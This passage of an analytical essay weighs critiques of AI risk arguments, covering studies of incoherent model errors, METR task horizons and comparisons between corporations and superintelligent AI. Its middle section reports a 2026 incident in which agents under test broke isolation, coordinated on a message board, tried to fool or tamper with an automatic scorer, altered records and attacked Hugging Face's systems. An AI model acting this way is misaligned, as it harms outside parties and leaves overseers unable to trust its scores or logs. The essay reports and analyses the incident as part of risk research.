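Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually running each question at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions might have caused both the longer reasoning and the incoherence, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

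Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with size, in a noisy trend. In an artificial task, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, as if they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

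This is evidence against the paperclip machine, which never loses track of its goal. But incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise even as a system becomes more reliable in every respect. The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 | 2 | 10 | 20% |
| Newer model | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| Average of ten independent answers from the newer model | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |

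The newer model is two and a half times as incoherent as the older one, although its answers vary half as much. The last row shows the effect of averaging several attempts, a remedy that Hägele and colleagues tested. Averaging divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged, so most of the remaining error is consistent. They warn that this is seldom practical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, but they expect other kinds of error correction to work in a similar way. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also reduced incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. Farrell and Shalizi write that scaling can't readily solve the problem, which is a fair reading, but engineers can try other methods too.

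Hägele and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that incoherence is to be expected, because only a tiny fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave would steadily optimise one fixed quantity. This argument has the same weakness that Goertzel found in rationalist arguments about random goals, because training doesn't pick a system at random. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge this when they write that nobody should expect optimisers "without considerable effort", but AI companies are making that effort.

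Their most important qualification is that they believe the training objective in the tasks they used matched what people wanted. Where the two differ, they worry that the mismatch will account for most of the error as models improve, because the other sources of error shrink. A capable system would then pursue the wrong goal quite consistently.

### How long a task a model can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks and then tests models on them. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a few weeks before the Science paper appeared, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026 METR estimated that an early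 version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. The tasks are mostly software work with results that a program can check, and the hours measure how long people need, not how long the model runs. A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard. If we make the simplifying assumption that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work, its chance of finishing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the 50 percent horizon. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would then finish 80 percent of tasks that take people a little under four hours, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take them about ten minutes.

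Long horizons and incoherent errors are therefore compatible, because METR counts successes while Hägele and colleagues describe failures. A model can finish increasingly long jobs and still go wrong in a different way each time it fails. But finishing a day's work requires holding to an aim through many intermediate steps, so "generating plausible text" describes the models less well than it did when their horizon was a few minutes.

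### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep each one isolated. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

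The agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had a task that was impossible because of a flaw in the test. Within hours they found a general way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automatic scorer to check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with it. This led them to attack Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's scorer didn't check how answers were produced, so the agents could have cheated successfully from the start without attacking Hugging Face.

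Words like "expected" and "purpose" are shorthand here for what the agents wrote in their reasoning and then acted on. A reader who shares Farrell's view will object to these words, but it is hard to describe the episode without them, because the agents' actions make little sense unless they were trying to get a passing score and were wrong about the scorer. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating something as an agent whenever attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour better than other descriptions do. These were agents by Dennett's standard, since the statistics of human text would not have predicted that they would attack Hugging Face.

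In one of the first press accounts, Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating, and that OpenAI had found no malicious intent. The absence of malice still seems right, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR (2025) had already described systems that cheated despite being aware that this went against users' intentions. "Aware" could be too strong, because a model's written reasoning may be a poor guide to what goes on inside it, but the rule appeared in that reasoning and the models still broke it.

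The circumstances were unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames an internal research model and notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. In its technical report, OpenAI maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. Yet CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, and that alignment had failed as much as security had. The Decoder adds that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

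The investigation had limits too. OpenAI set its scope and could redact what it considered confidential, and there was so much material that the three researchers had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their admission that "these agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human researchers". The approximate number of agents is probably more reliable than any detailed judgement about their motives.

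The incident also bears on Gopnik's experiment, since the agents found a new use for an everyday tool without being given a list of three objects to choose from. They made a message board out of shared infrastructure that OpenAI had provided for something else. This wasn't a controlled test, however, and some of what looks inventive may have come from the vast amount of text about software and its weaknesses in the models' training data.

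The case provides evidence both for and against the argument of Hägele and colleagues. Some 700 agents worked on related projects in the same direction, which looks much more like bias than variance. But the researchers had also warned about this situation, in which what earns the reward differs from what people want. Many accidents similarly involve a faulty test, a mistaken belief and a sensible-looking series of steps that leads to an absurd result.

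### Harm without intentions

The critics' own examples show that harm doesn't require intentions. The 2008 crash, for example, didn't require any banker to want it. Farrell and colleagues write that central banks had reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building up. Shalizi's 2010 post said that markets and bureaucracies have a "drive" to absorb more of the world but no purpose. If a system without a purpose can cause a famine, then proving that a language model has no purpose does little to show that it is safe.

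The critics conclude from comparing AI to markets, states and corporations that its dangers will be familiar and that people can respond in familiar ways, by building institutions that hold the new system in check. The Science paper lists libel law, peer review, election law, deposit insurance and securities regulators, all of which took sustained political effort and needed repeated revision. Whether that approach carries over to AI depends more on what the system does when something gets in its way than on intentions.

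A bank that ignores housing prices doesn't look for ways around a rule about them unless somebody in the bank sees a profit in it. Markets do get around obstacles such as prohibitions, but they do it through people who want money, and the police can arrest those people. The July agents looked for workarounds themselves. When they met an impossible task, they tried another way, and when they expected the scorer to reject their answers, they worked on the scorer. A regulator can expect a rule to hold for a while if it governs a process that merely has side effects. A system that searches for a way past the rule needs much more supervision, whether or not it has what a philosopher would call an intention.

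Goal-directedness is only the first premise of the rationalists' argument, however, and these agents were only trying to pass small tests that would soon be over. Their target was the automatic scorer, and Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", although they altered parts of the record in more than 7 percent of the transcripts he and his colleagues examined.

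Bostrom's list of instrumental goals fits the agents' behavior fairly well, but not perfectly. Some agents joined the attack to get credentials and access to shared infrastructure, which counts as acquiring resources for a further goal. The evidence for self-preservation is less clear. Several agents agreed to end their own runs early, or to risk failing their task, so that the others could learn something about the scorer. Some of those who took such risks had already seen an answer they weren't supposed to have and expected the scorer to fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. This doesn't contradict Bostrom, who treats survival only as a means to other goals. But it suggests that "an agent will resist being switched off" is too simple a forecast, particularly when the agent has a thousand near-copies.

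### A crowd of agents as an institution

Wijk and colleagues describe agents dividing up work in ways that a student of organisations would recognise. One agent set up the message board. A later agent with the same task took over the first agent's research notes, concluded that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything", and began handing out work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that began with this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, putting it on hold and vetoing it. Experienced agents warned new ones not to look at the forbidden answers.

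The agents even had something like an official category, "poisoned", for any agent that had seen an illegitimate answer, and the label affected which jobs an agent was willing to take on. Like Scott's land registers, it simplified things enough for strangers to act on it. But it rested on a mistake about the scorer, so hundreds of agents organised their work around a distinction that made no difference.

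If this was an institution, Farrell and his co-authors were right about something that many rationalists had neglected. The damage depended on division of labour, shared records and rules, so an account of any one agent's goals would leave out most of what happened. Herbert Simon, the political scientist and AI pioneer on whom Farrell and Shalizi draw, saw organisations as a way for people of limited ability to manage problems too complex for any one of them. This fits the July agents well. Each was unreliable, but sharing results on a board can catch or cancel individual errors, somewhat as averaging does in Hägele's experiment. Averaging does not remove shared mistakes, though, such as the agents' belief about the scorer.

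The Science paper had proposed building "society-like" groups in which different models debate one another from different perspectives. The July crowd was a poor version of this because one internal model did most of the work. Human institutions correct themselves partly because their members differ and can refuse to cooperate. A crowd of near-copies could coordinate more easily but be worse at detecting when it has gone wrong.

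This reading supports the rationalists at least as much as their critics. Unlike markets and bureaucracies, which depend on people, this institution had no human members who could resign from it or vote it out. The reading also weakens Grace's objection that one clever machine would be as helpless as a genius in the Stone Age, since in July the agents built a crude society of their own within a few days.

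It still depended on people for electricity, chips and a company willing to keep the runs going. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar who shares much of Farrell's view of AI as a cultural technology, makes this kind of dependence central in *The marionette theater of AI*. He compares the agents that now post on social media, make plans and keep notes to remember people by to a witch's familiars, because each needs a human patron to pay for the computer and set its policies. This usefully corrects talk of machines escaping into the wild, but a patron can pay for everything and still not get what he wants, as OpenAI found. Activity on the board fell away after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. According to Greenblatt, the compromise of OpenAI's own systems still went on past the following day.

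In July the crowd coordinated without users. Neither Vinge's idea that a large network and its users might wake up nor the critics' comparison with human institutions quite covers this. Nothing that happened suggests that the crowd woke up or that it was more intelligent than a competent team of human hackers.

### What depended on the models of 2023

The account of where models come from has held up best. Large models do begin as condensed human writing, and the people who wrote it, rated the answers and built the tests are easy to forget. This part of the argument explains disputes over copyright, wages and ownership, and it remains true when a model becomes part of an agent. The claim that models connect users with authors has held up less consistently. It still describes someone who wants help with a cover letter, but it explains little about 70,000 messages that agents wrote for other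 agents without any user asking for them.

The *Science* paper's sentence about scaling may also be correct as written. Larger text predictors might never have become agents on their own. But engineers took the same large models and added training on results and a loop that lets a model act. So even if the sentence is literally true, it doesn't justify the reassurance that readers were likely to take from it.

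The comparison with library catalogues and the description of models as simply generating text fit the chatbots of 2023, which also produced the scores on the tool experiment. The claim that models are "not agents in the making" is also tied to those chatbots, at least on the thin definition of agency that the fear requires. Farrell and Shalizi could drop the words "category error" and keep nearly all of their research programme, because they mostly want to know how AI changes relations among people and institutions, and an agent can change those as much as a catalogue can.

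The critics may still be right under the demanding definition. The July agents built a theory of the scorer and acted on it, which meets much of what Farrell and colleagues require, but their final goal was still the one their task had given them. Even when agents made sacrifices for the group, they did so to help the other agents get a passing score. A better test of whether a model has goals of its own would be whether it pursues an aim that no task supplied and keeps that aim from one job to the next.

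## Corporations as slow artificial intelligences

A company can pursue the same aim for a century while its staff and products change. No AI system has existed that long. The novelist Charles Stross thinks the history of companies is a good guide to how AI will behave. *Dude, you broke the future!* (Stross, 2018), the text of a talk he gave to a hackers' congress in Leipzig in December 2017, calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" and dates their development to between 1553 and 1844. In 1844 the British parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which let anyone register a company as a separate legal person for a fee. The earlier date probably refers to the founding of the London trading venture that became the Muscovy Company.

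### Companies as maximisers

Stross argues that a company is a kind of AI. Companies are artificial because people created them, and the law lets them own property and sue as if they were individuals. They pursue goals, and they can replace anyone who works for them, much as a body replaces its cells. Shalizi refused to attribute a purpose to markets and bureaucracies, but Stross does attribute one to companies. His case is stronger because a board can adopt a goal, write it down and dismiss managers who ignore it.

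Stross then applies the paperclip example to Elon Musk, who fears such a machine. He describes Musk's companies as maximisers of batteries (Tesla), of cargo sent into orbit (SpaceX) and of solar panels (Solar City). All of them need revenue, as do breweries and insurers, because a firm without revenue goes bust or a bigger firm buys it. Stross calls this instrumental convergence, and it illustrates fairly well Bostrom's thesis that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

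But Stross also calls revenue the companies' implicit paperclip goal, and in Bostrom's scheme the paperclips are the final goal. Whether profit is a firm's final goal or a means to it matters when the firm's product loses money. A firm whose final goal was making batteries would keep making them at a loss for as long as anyone would lend it money, while a firm whose final goal was profit would sell the factories and move into a more profitable business. Real firms do some of each. Stross says that existing companies, unlike the naive paperclip maximiser, have several agendas at once: the stated goal, profit, expansion and the wishes of whoever is in charge. This is a large concession, since the danger of the paperclip machine comes from having no other goal that competes with making paperclips.

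Stross's best evidence is the car industry, which together with the oil, road-building and insurance industries forms what he calls a paperclip-maximising ecosystem. About one and a quarter million people a year die in road accidents as a side effect, though nobody in these industries wants the deaths. But Stross also credits government regulation with making cars safer. In the 1930s turn signals and brakes on all four wheels were optional, and seat belts still weren't standard in the 1950s.

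According to Stross, regulators can fail in two ways. They can be captured by the industry they regulate, because most people who understand a complicated technology well enough to regulate it come from that industry and may go on serving their former colleagues. They can also lag behind the technology. The European Union's rule on cookie notices would have been useful on the web of 1993 but arrived in 2011. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, said in 1995 that it went through five years' worth of change every year. By that measure, the 18-year delay was equivalent to about 90 years.

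Stross concludes that these controls would work even worse against "true AIs", which change too fast for the law to follow. He thinks the old, slow AIs have already damaged democracy and that the new ones will do more harm. Someone who cites him only to show that AI is nothing new leaves out his warning about the new ones.

His forecasts have had mixed success. He correctly predicted that within a decade almost anyone would be able to fake a realistic video of someone else, though he based this on the neural networks of 2017, not on company history. He also saw little sign that self-directed AI was on the way, or that anyone outside a few university departments wanted it, but companies now compete to build it.

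### Earlier versions of the idea

Stross said that he had been writing about corporations in this way since 2010, and that he found a similar essay by Ted Chiang on capitalism halfway through preparing the talk. Boing Boing (2017) reported the talk within days, and its writer claimed to share his view. The comparison then spread beyond science fiction. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* recommended it to economists as a template for thinking about non-human minds, and Mishra (2025) used it in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* to discuss AI and education.

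Rationalists had discussed the comparison well before the talk. In *The UFAI among us* ("UFAI" means "unfriendly AI"), LessWrong contributor Phil Goetz asked readers whether they would be less afraid of an AI that used people as its components, then told them they probably already belonged to one. He considered corporations poor AI designs because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. One reader commented that Stross seemed to think along the same lines, so it is hard to say who had the idea first.

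Sebastian Benthall, who later argued that the limits of prediction would prevent an intelligence explosion, made a related case in a 2012 LessWrong post, *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*. He counts both people and computers as parts of an organisation. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, had told him that organisations weren't superintelligent because none beats even the median person at everything people do, from composing music to proving theorems. Muehlhauser added that an organisation's brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse.

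Benthall replied that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, and that an organisation can buy a warehouse full of AI. His first reply is weak, because by this standard a chess program would be broadly intelligent. The second is better, but it weakens the contrast he wants to draw, because a company that became superintelligent this way would have the machine the rationalists fear.

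One reader objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns as they grow. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway."

### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and thinks qualitatively better. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system whose performance across many very general fields vastly exceeds that of "any current cognitive system". No existing company can meet that definition, because existing companies are among the current systems.

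Companies still resemble the collective form more than the other two. AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductory articles, notes that a company can design every part of a smartphone, which no individual could do. But companies lack speed, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. The site also says that ten thousand average physicists probably could not have invented general relativity as Einstein did.

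Yudkowsky wrote a longer comparison, *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, for Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to start. It separates tasks that can be split among many people from those that can't. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if Microsoft had tried to win at Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its best player, who would have lost to the world champion.

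Yudkowsky and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, both cite the chess game Garry Kasparov won against a large online crowd. The example is striking, but it is only one game, and Kasparov was the strongest player in the world while most of the crowd were amateurs. It suggests that adding players doesn't easily make up for a large gap in skill, but a crowd may still play better than its average member.

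Laboratory experiments are more informative about groups of similar people. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews several, and in most of them groups did better than individuals. In a 1932 study of reasoning puzzles, groups of four solved problems much more often than people working alone. When nobody could solve a problem, the suggestions groups rejected were mostly wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer had spotted the mistake. In a 1938 study, groups were better at solving crosswords but not at making them, perhaps because a crossword has to fit together as a whole.

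A 1952 study of twenty-questions games found that groups of four did no better than groups of two. A 2010 study found that a group's success on varied tasks depended more on how well its members coordinated than on the intelligence of its average or smartest member. Both studies used small groups and short tasks, so they provide little direct evidence about a company with 100,000 employees, but they suggest that adding people can stop helping quite early.

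### The best of a thousand ideas

Miles tried to work out how much a company gains from having many people, starting with specialisation. Engineers who specialise in engines, aerodynamics, structures and electronics can together design a rocket that none of them could design alone. The team has a wider range of skills than any one person, but in each subject it is only as good as its specialist.

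To do better within one subject, everyone on the team can suggest an idea and the team can use the best. Miles's model gives each idea a score from a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. If n people each have one independent idea, the expected score of the best is

E = 100 + 20 × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two people, 1.54 for ten, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

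| People | Expected best, deviation of 20 | Expected best, deviation of 10 | Figure Miles gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 106 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | 115 | none |
| 100 | 150 | 125 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 132 | about 135 |

Miles's simulated figures don't match the standard deviation of 20 that he describes. They fit one between 10 and 12.5, so he may have run the simulation with a different setting. The mistake understates how capable corporations are in his model, but returns diminish either way. With a deviation of 20, the first nine colleagues add 31 points to one person's average, the next 90 add 19, and the next 900 add 15. Miles jokingly leaves the case of seven billion people to viewers who know more statistics, and the answer is about 228.

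The best idea from a team of a thousand will score below 152 only about once in a hundred attempts, whereas one person working alone would beat that score about once in 220. Miles calls the team superintelligent in this sense. But it will never have an idea that no human could have, because one of its members has to think of it. A machine needn't have this limit. If its average idea scored 165, it would match the thousand people by itself, and the best of a thousand independent ideas from it would score about 230, slightly more than the figure for all of humanity.

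Miles warns that his model overstates the ability of corporations because it treats people's ideas as independent, when colleagues tend to think alike. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is ρ, the gain from numbers is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the thousand people reach 146 instead of 165. The problem is probably worse for copies of one AI model, which have had identical training. Yudkowsky counts perfect copying among a machine's advantages over a company. Copies should be very good at carrying out a plan together, but a thousand of them may come up with few plans that one would have missed.

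Miles's other caveat is that someone has to recognise the best idea. If managers misjudge each idea by a random amount that varies as widely as the ideas themselves, the thousand people reach 146 again, even if their ideas are fully independent. The problem is worse if very good ideas look bad. Miles's example is move 37 in a 2016 game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but Miles thinks it more or less won the game. A company playing Go would almost certainly have rejected it. If managers mistook every idea above 150 for a blunder, the company could hire a million more employees and never score higher than 150.

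This limit applies more to a single company than to an economy. An engineer whose boss rejects a good idea can take it to a competitor or start a firm, and customers may discover its value even though no manager did. A company can also test a rocket design by flying it, although, as Miles notes, finding a bad design through an explosion is expensive. Machines can face the same limit. A model trained on human ratings learns to produce what raters recognise as good, while one trained on an automatic test, as AlphaGo was on winning or losing, can surpass human judgement. The difference between a company and a machine is therefore largest where a computer can easily check success.

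### Throughput and latency

Stross calls corporations slow, but they can do a huge amount of work in a day. Miles explains this with a distinction from computer networking. Throughput is how much gets through a system in a given time, and latency is how long one item takes to get through. A posted disk holding a terabyte of data might arrive in two days, while a 56-kilobit modem would need about four and a half years to send the same data. The post therefore has better throughput, but the modem has better latency because its first character arrives almost at once.

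Adding people to a company speeds up its work only if the work can be divided among them. Ten people can add up a list of a thousand numbers by taking a hundred each. They can't split a simulation this way if each second depends on the one before, because whoever gets the second half has nothing to start from. Similarly, if five managers have to approve a decision in turn and each takes a day, the decision takes five days, and hiring more managers won't shorten it. Since a company consists of people, it can't react faster than they do, and in practice it usually reacts more slowly.

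Miles thinks slowness is a large part of why companies are controllable, since even governments can sometimes act before a company has adapted. Stross makes nearly the same point when he worries about AIs that change faster than the law. The two disagree about the Singularity, but both think that people have been protected because corporations are slow, and that machines may not be.

Yudkowsky adds that speed could turn a small lead into a large one. If one AI project is two months ahead of its closest rival when its system starts to think a thousand times faster than a person, those two months would give it about 167 years' worth of thinking. The lead would matter less if the work also required experiments, factories or other people's cooperation, none of which would speed up a thousandfold. Still, no company has ever had a lead like that over its competitors.

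### How well corporations pursue their goals

Arbital also tests corporations for instrumental efficiency. A system has this property, relative to people, if no person can find a better way for it to reach its goals. Modern chess programs come close to it relative to most players. When a program makes an odd move, a sensible spectator assumes the move is good and tries to see why.

An unsigned comment under the AI Impacts survey points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had known for some time that keeping the executive was a mistake. The comment concludes that corporations aren't superintelligences. A reply reasonably objects that efficiency is relative, so a company might be inefficient compared with a market and still be hard for its neighbours or its regulator to outwit.

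Yudkowsky also finds little sign that companies improve their own thinking at a basic level. They can reorganise, but most of their intelligence is in human brains, which they can't redesign. Attempts at something similar tend to end in more bureaucracy. One reader disagreed in the discussion of Goetz's post, suggesting that a present-day company sent back to the 1950s, with only that decade's technology, would quickly outmanoeuvre its competitors because of its better management methods. This may well be true, and it would show that companies do get better at improving themselves. But the example covers fifty years of progress, which is too slow to count as an explosion.

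Goetz was more interested in what companies want. He observed that they value loyalty, alliances, status and independence, as people do, and he doubted that they simply copy their employees. Suppose Joe, an Apple employee, wants Joe to have more money. If Apple had copied his goal, it would want that too. Instead, it acts as though it wants more money for Apple. Goetz inferred that competition produces such values in any reasonably intelligent system, whatever its parts, and that other AIs might develop them too.

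His readers found several problems with this. Some people regard the pay of American executives as evidence that Joe does sometimes get his way. Companies also merge, don't get bored and rarely show compassion for one another, so their values only partly resemble human ones. Most seriously, the values Goetz lists are useful to almost any competitor, which makes them poor evidence of kindness. Goetz accepted this in a reply to one comment, writing that companies with human-like values might treat people as people treat cattle.

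Yudkowsky thinks corporations are restrained by the people who work for them. Some tobacco companies have behaved like psychopaths towards outsiders, but their employees might still object to being turned into paperclips. A company's interests also differ from those of its staff. If it gained from murdering a rival's chief executive, much of the gain would go to shareholders, while the employees who arranged the murder would risk prison. Companies therefore pursue some of Bostrom's instrumental goals some of the time, but few of their employees would do anything it took to keep the company in existence.

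### Three conclusions from the comparison

Miles notices that people who compare corporations with misaligned superintelligences draw three incompatible conclusions, depending mostly on their politics. Some conclude that corporations threaten human values and should be controlled much more tightly or abolished. Others say that corporations have made humanity far richer with fairly minor side effects, so misaligned superintelligence is nothing to worry about. A third group says that societies have learned to get useful work out of corporations without letting them kill everyone, and that the same methods might work on AI. Miles sets aside the first two arguments and addresses the third.

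If corporations do serious harm, that is a reason to control them more tightly whatever happens with AI, but it doesn't make AI any safer.

The reassuring conclusion relies on the clean record of corporations, which is too short to rule out a substantial risk. If the risk that corporations would destroy humanity had been the same every year since 1844, 182 years without a disaster would be statistically compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a risk as high as 1.6 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of a disaster within a century would be about 80 percent. Nobody believes the risk from corporations is anywhere near that high, because we know how they work and can't see how they would destroy humanity. That confidence doesn't carry over to machines that nobody understands well. Yudkowsky considers it a fallacy to treat something as harmless merely because it has a precedent.

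Methods used to control corporations may also help control AI. AI Impacts suggests studying how people have tried to restrain powerful institutions in advance, and whether this works only by making the institutions less capable. There are centuries of evidence to draw on, but many of the methods work on the people inside the company. Prosecutors can charge a director personally, and a whistleblower can go to the newspapers. AI Impacts adds that physical barriers stop people more reliably than they stop software. Inspections and licences might carry over to AI quite well because they act on the company that runs the system, but they don't give the system itself an incentive to behave well.

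### An argument that seems to prove too much

Grace uses the comparison to test the rationalists' reasoning. An argument proves too much if the same steps, applied to a different subject, lead to a plainly false conclusion. Grace takes her own three-step reconstruction of the case that AI will destroy or displace humanity, replaces AI systems with corporations, and finds that the argument still seems to work.

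The first step becomes the claim that any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Owners want companies that pursue objectives, just as customers want AI systems that do. Nobody produces a corporation by machine learning, so that part of the argument doesn't apply, though Grace thinks it is unimportant. Yudkowsky would object that companies aren't coherent enough, since a manager may pass up a profit out of laziness or fear of a lawsuit. This distinguishes companies from the paperclip machine, but less clearly from actual AI systems, which also make errors that don't consistently serve any one goal.

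In the second step, the corporation's goals turn out to be extremely bad for humanity. Writing everything people care about into a company's charter is as hard as writing it into a machine. The goal "maximise revenue" can serve the owners well for years, until the company has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that harm everyone else. Even if the owners choose a harmless goal, managers may pursue another. Grace agrees that corporate goals differ from human ones, but notes that they overlap enough for many people to be glad that corporations exist. A defender of the original argument can answer that they overlap because companies need customers and employees, which usually makes the worst goals bad for business. An AI system would have the same incentive to avoid those goals only as long as it needed people.

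The third step is that corporations with bad goals could take control of the future, either quickly through superior technology and strategy or slowly by accumulating wealth and power. Corporations are already more capable than any individual, which is enough to meet Grace's definition of "superhuman." The argument identifies real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone considers corporations a threat to human existence.

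Grace expects her critics to say that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, or that they aren't clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that the original argument should then include these differences among its premises. If the danger requires a system that is much cleverer than a corporation, more coherent and free of human staff, someone has to show that AI will be like that. This is a fair demand. It shows that human extinction doesn't follow merely from AI being more capable than people and having different goals, though it doesn't refute the rationalists.

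Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A company has relatively few people, their aims only partly agree, and they lose a lot of effort to poor coordination, so the company's abilities can't grow as far as an AI system's could. They also change the original argument for AI risk from the claim that a slightly superhuman system would be dangerous to the claim that people will keep building more capable systems until some of them could overpower humanity. Nobody can make corporations that powerful, at least not by the same means.

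This answers Grace's objection, but the new version depends on a threshold that may rise. One reader pointed out to Jenner and Treutlein that 168 Spanish soldiers began the conquest of the Inca Empire, and that a much smaller modern force could probably beat the same opponents. By Jenner and Treutlein's reasoning, as weapons improve, one soldier should eventually be able to take over the world. This hasn't happened, because everyone else's defences improved too, and because most soldiers don't want to seize power and couldn't trust their fellow plotters if they did. People may likewise get better at controlling AI and use some AI systems to watch others. One of the two agreed that their response hadn't dealt with this well, but he expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it. The remaining disagreement is about how fast each will improve, and whether AI systems would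 collude more easily than soldiers do.

### Governments as the better comparison

Yudkowsky complained in the discussion of Goetz's post that people who call corporations superintelligences seldom say the same of governments or religions. Someone replying later to Grace on a forum for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) turned this complaint into an argument. The governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any corporation. If the most powerful AI systems are the ones to worry about, they should be compared with the most powerful human organisations, which have a far worse record than corporations.

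Governments have built stockpiles of nuclear weapons that could kill a large part of humanity, and have apparently come close to using them several times. A nuclear war would resemble the rapid version of Grace's third step, though it would probably be less complete. Some governments have also seized enormous power and brought disaster on their people, which resembles the slow version. No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. According to the reply, new technology could change both of these facts, though this is not likely.

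Corporations may also have a mild record because governments keep them in check. No government would let a large company keep its own nuclear arsenal, though some companies might want one. The English East India Company, to which the state had delegated some of its powers, had its own army and ruled much of India until the British Crown took over in 1858. Grace's comparison therefore omits an important condition, which is that something stronger can usually stop a corporation. Nothing comparable would restrain an AI system that was stronger than any government.

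The reply's only conclusion is that the record of governments leaves the matter unclear, and this seems right. Governments have come closer to the predicted catastrophe than corporations have, but people have survived several thousand years of government. A defender of Grace could add that governments, like corporations, need their staff to cooperate.

This dependence on people is probably the most important difference between either kind of organisation and the machine that rationalists fear. An order to kill everyone would be very hard to carry out, because the people who receive it are among the intended victims. This could change. Stross remarks that companies relied entirely on human employees for their internal work for their first century and a half, but are now automating it at an increasing rate. The slow AIs he describes have been safe partly because they need people, and they are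 spending money to remove that need. A firm that no longer needed people would be much closer to the machine in Grace's original argument than to the companies she compares that machine with.

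## Explaining the fear by the people who hold it

Ted Chiang also saw a resemblance between corporations and the machines that rationalists fear, and he used it to explain the fear. *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, argues that technologists who imagine a superintelligent machine are really imagining their own companies. Other critics explain the fear as a religion. Both explanations are about the people who hold the fear, so neither supports a conclusion about machines without further argument.

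### The strawberry machine

Chiang starts with an example that Elon Musk gave to Vanity Fair in 2017. An AI built to pick strawberries redesigns itself to pick more and more of them, and eventually turns the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields, wiping out humanity as a side effect. This is Bostrom's paperclip machine with a different product. Most people find the story absurd, but Chiang argues that many technologists don't because they are used to companies that behave this way.

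Chiang compares the machine to technology companies. It ignores the consequences of pursuing its goal, like a start-up that cares only about market share, and it grows exponentially until it has no competitors. It also accepts no outside control, and Chiang thinks technology companies have assumed since the 1990s that governments should not regulate the internet. One of his examples is Uber, which wanted more drivers with new cars. It persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and then deducted the payments from their earnings.

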